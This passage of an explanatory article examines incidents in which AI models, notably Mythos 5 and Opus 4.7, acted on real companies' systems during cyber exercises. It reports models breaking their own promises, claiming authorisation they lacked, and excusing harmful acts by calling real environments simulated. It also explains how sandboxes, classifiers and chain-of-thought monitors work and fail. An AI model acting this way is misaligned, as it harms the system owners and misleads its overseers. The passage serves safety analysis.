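The model's promises were also unreliable. When researchers asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases, it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The promises may have been sincere, but they depended on the model correctly judging whether the target was real, and it kept getting that wrong.

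Some other self-reports were accurate. Opus 4.7 correctly answered that its target was a real company 89 per cent of the time, although it also claimed to have authorisation 75 per cent of the time. When researchers asked who had given that authorisation, it always conceded that nobody had authorised an attack on a real company's system. This was true, but judging how reliable such answers are in general would require asking the same question of a model that did have permission. If that model conceded just as readily, the answer would show only that the question was leading.

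The chain of thought has stronger evidence in its favour than the Mythos 5 case suggests. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real but part of the exercise. If that was its reason for continuing, evidence that the company was real should have made no difference, and evidence that it lacked permission should have stopped it. The replays agreed on both points:

| Change to Opus 4.7's transcript | How often it still acted on the real company's system |
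|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The internal research model's written reasoning also affected what it did. It always backed off when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never did when the statement said the environment was simulated. This influence makes written reasoning worth monitoring, even though a model can leave out some of what affects its actions. Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and answers to questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

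Training can make the chain of thought less reliable. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that misconfigurations had caused some training runs to include the chain of thought. The company tries hard to prevent this, out of concern that it teaches models to hide their real reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

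Training may also explain why the errors went mostly one way. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that calls an uncertain environment simulated will usually be right during training. Anthropic thinks this may have biased its models towards that answer. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or application was not real. Those episodes do not show whether the model would recognise a real website or application.

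Probes don't depend on what the model writes, but they can detect only what people trained them to detect. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are meant to block activities such as writing malware. In a test that used probe scores on the models' actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each of the three transcripts. Since one flag ends a session, the classifiers would have stopped all three attacks.

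The classifiers would also have stopped the exercises. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was attacking the intended target as instructed. If a classifier flags each turn independently with a probability of 40 per cent, a permitted exercise has only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting ten turns, so Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during such tests. They are good at detecting attacks but poor at distinguishing an attack inside the sandbox from one outside it.

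A probe for whether a model believes its environment is real would address the question more directly, but training it would require examples where people already knew what the model believed. If those labels came from the model's own statements, the probe would learn to reproduce those statements. Researchers could instead tell the model plainly that one environment is real and another is simulated, but the resulting probe might not work when a model has convinced itself through its own reasoning.

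Even a perfect probe of a model's beliefs would not show whether the sandbox was sealed. If Mythos 5 believed that it was in a simulation, such a probe would have detected that belief while the package was running on 15 real machines. Finding out whether containment has failed requires a test of the network, though internal signals can help people predict what a model will do if it fails.

### Changes since the incidents

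By the end of August, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards, and it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also applies to its own tests:

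| Practice | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation | A connection that nobody knows about |
| Have the model look for ways out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox | A weakness that a configuration check misses |
| Confirm that the exercise can be solved | A model that looks elsewhere because its target is offline |
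| State which systems and actions are permitted | A model that treats anything it can reach as a target |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run | A boundary that fails after the run has started |

Prompts should express boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false, and a model that relies on it may misread everything it sees. The instruction applies however the network is set up, so a model that finds a connection has still been told not to use it.

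It is less clear how well models will follow such an instruction over a long run. In the replays, a reminder lost more than half its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, and the original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. An instruction given at the start may work better than one added after the model has begun an attack, but this loss of effect is a reason not to rely on wording alone.

New monitors also check actions in real time. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitors block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it built them after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

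Alarms also need someone to act on them. Anthropic found that staff reviewing its training environments had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

Anthropic describes its approach as several layers of protection, each of which it expects to fail sometimes. AISI similarly says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Layers like these help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. The prompt was not an independent layer, because it was bound to be wrong if the configuration was.

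Anthropic has also changed the tests it runs before releasing a model. Its earlier audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, partly because they had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. In a simulated exercise of that kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, notes that the system card (the developer's published safety report) for the later Mythos 5.2 has a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public software registries.

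In these tests, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. The tests therefore cannot measure how often a model mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. To measure that, researchers would need to put the model in a real environment, which containment exists to prevent. The results may overstate the danger if the models would recognise a real environment and stop, or understate it if they would make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

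### METR's investigation

Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how they were perceived, though its September assessment is harsher on its models than the July report. Anthropic also announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

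METR has since published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October assessment of part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Outside reviewers with this level of access can find weak arguments in a developer's report, but they can't discover a transcript the developer has overlooked.

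METR published a larger report on 5 November about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that the report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation by early November, so there is still no independent account of the four incidents based on the full transcripts.
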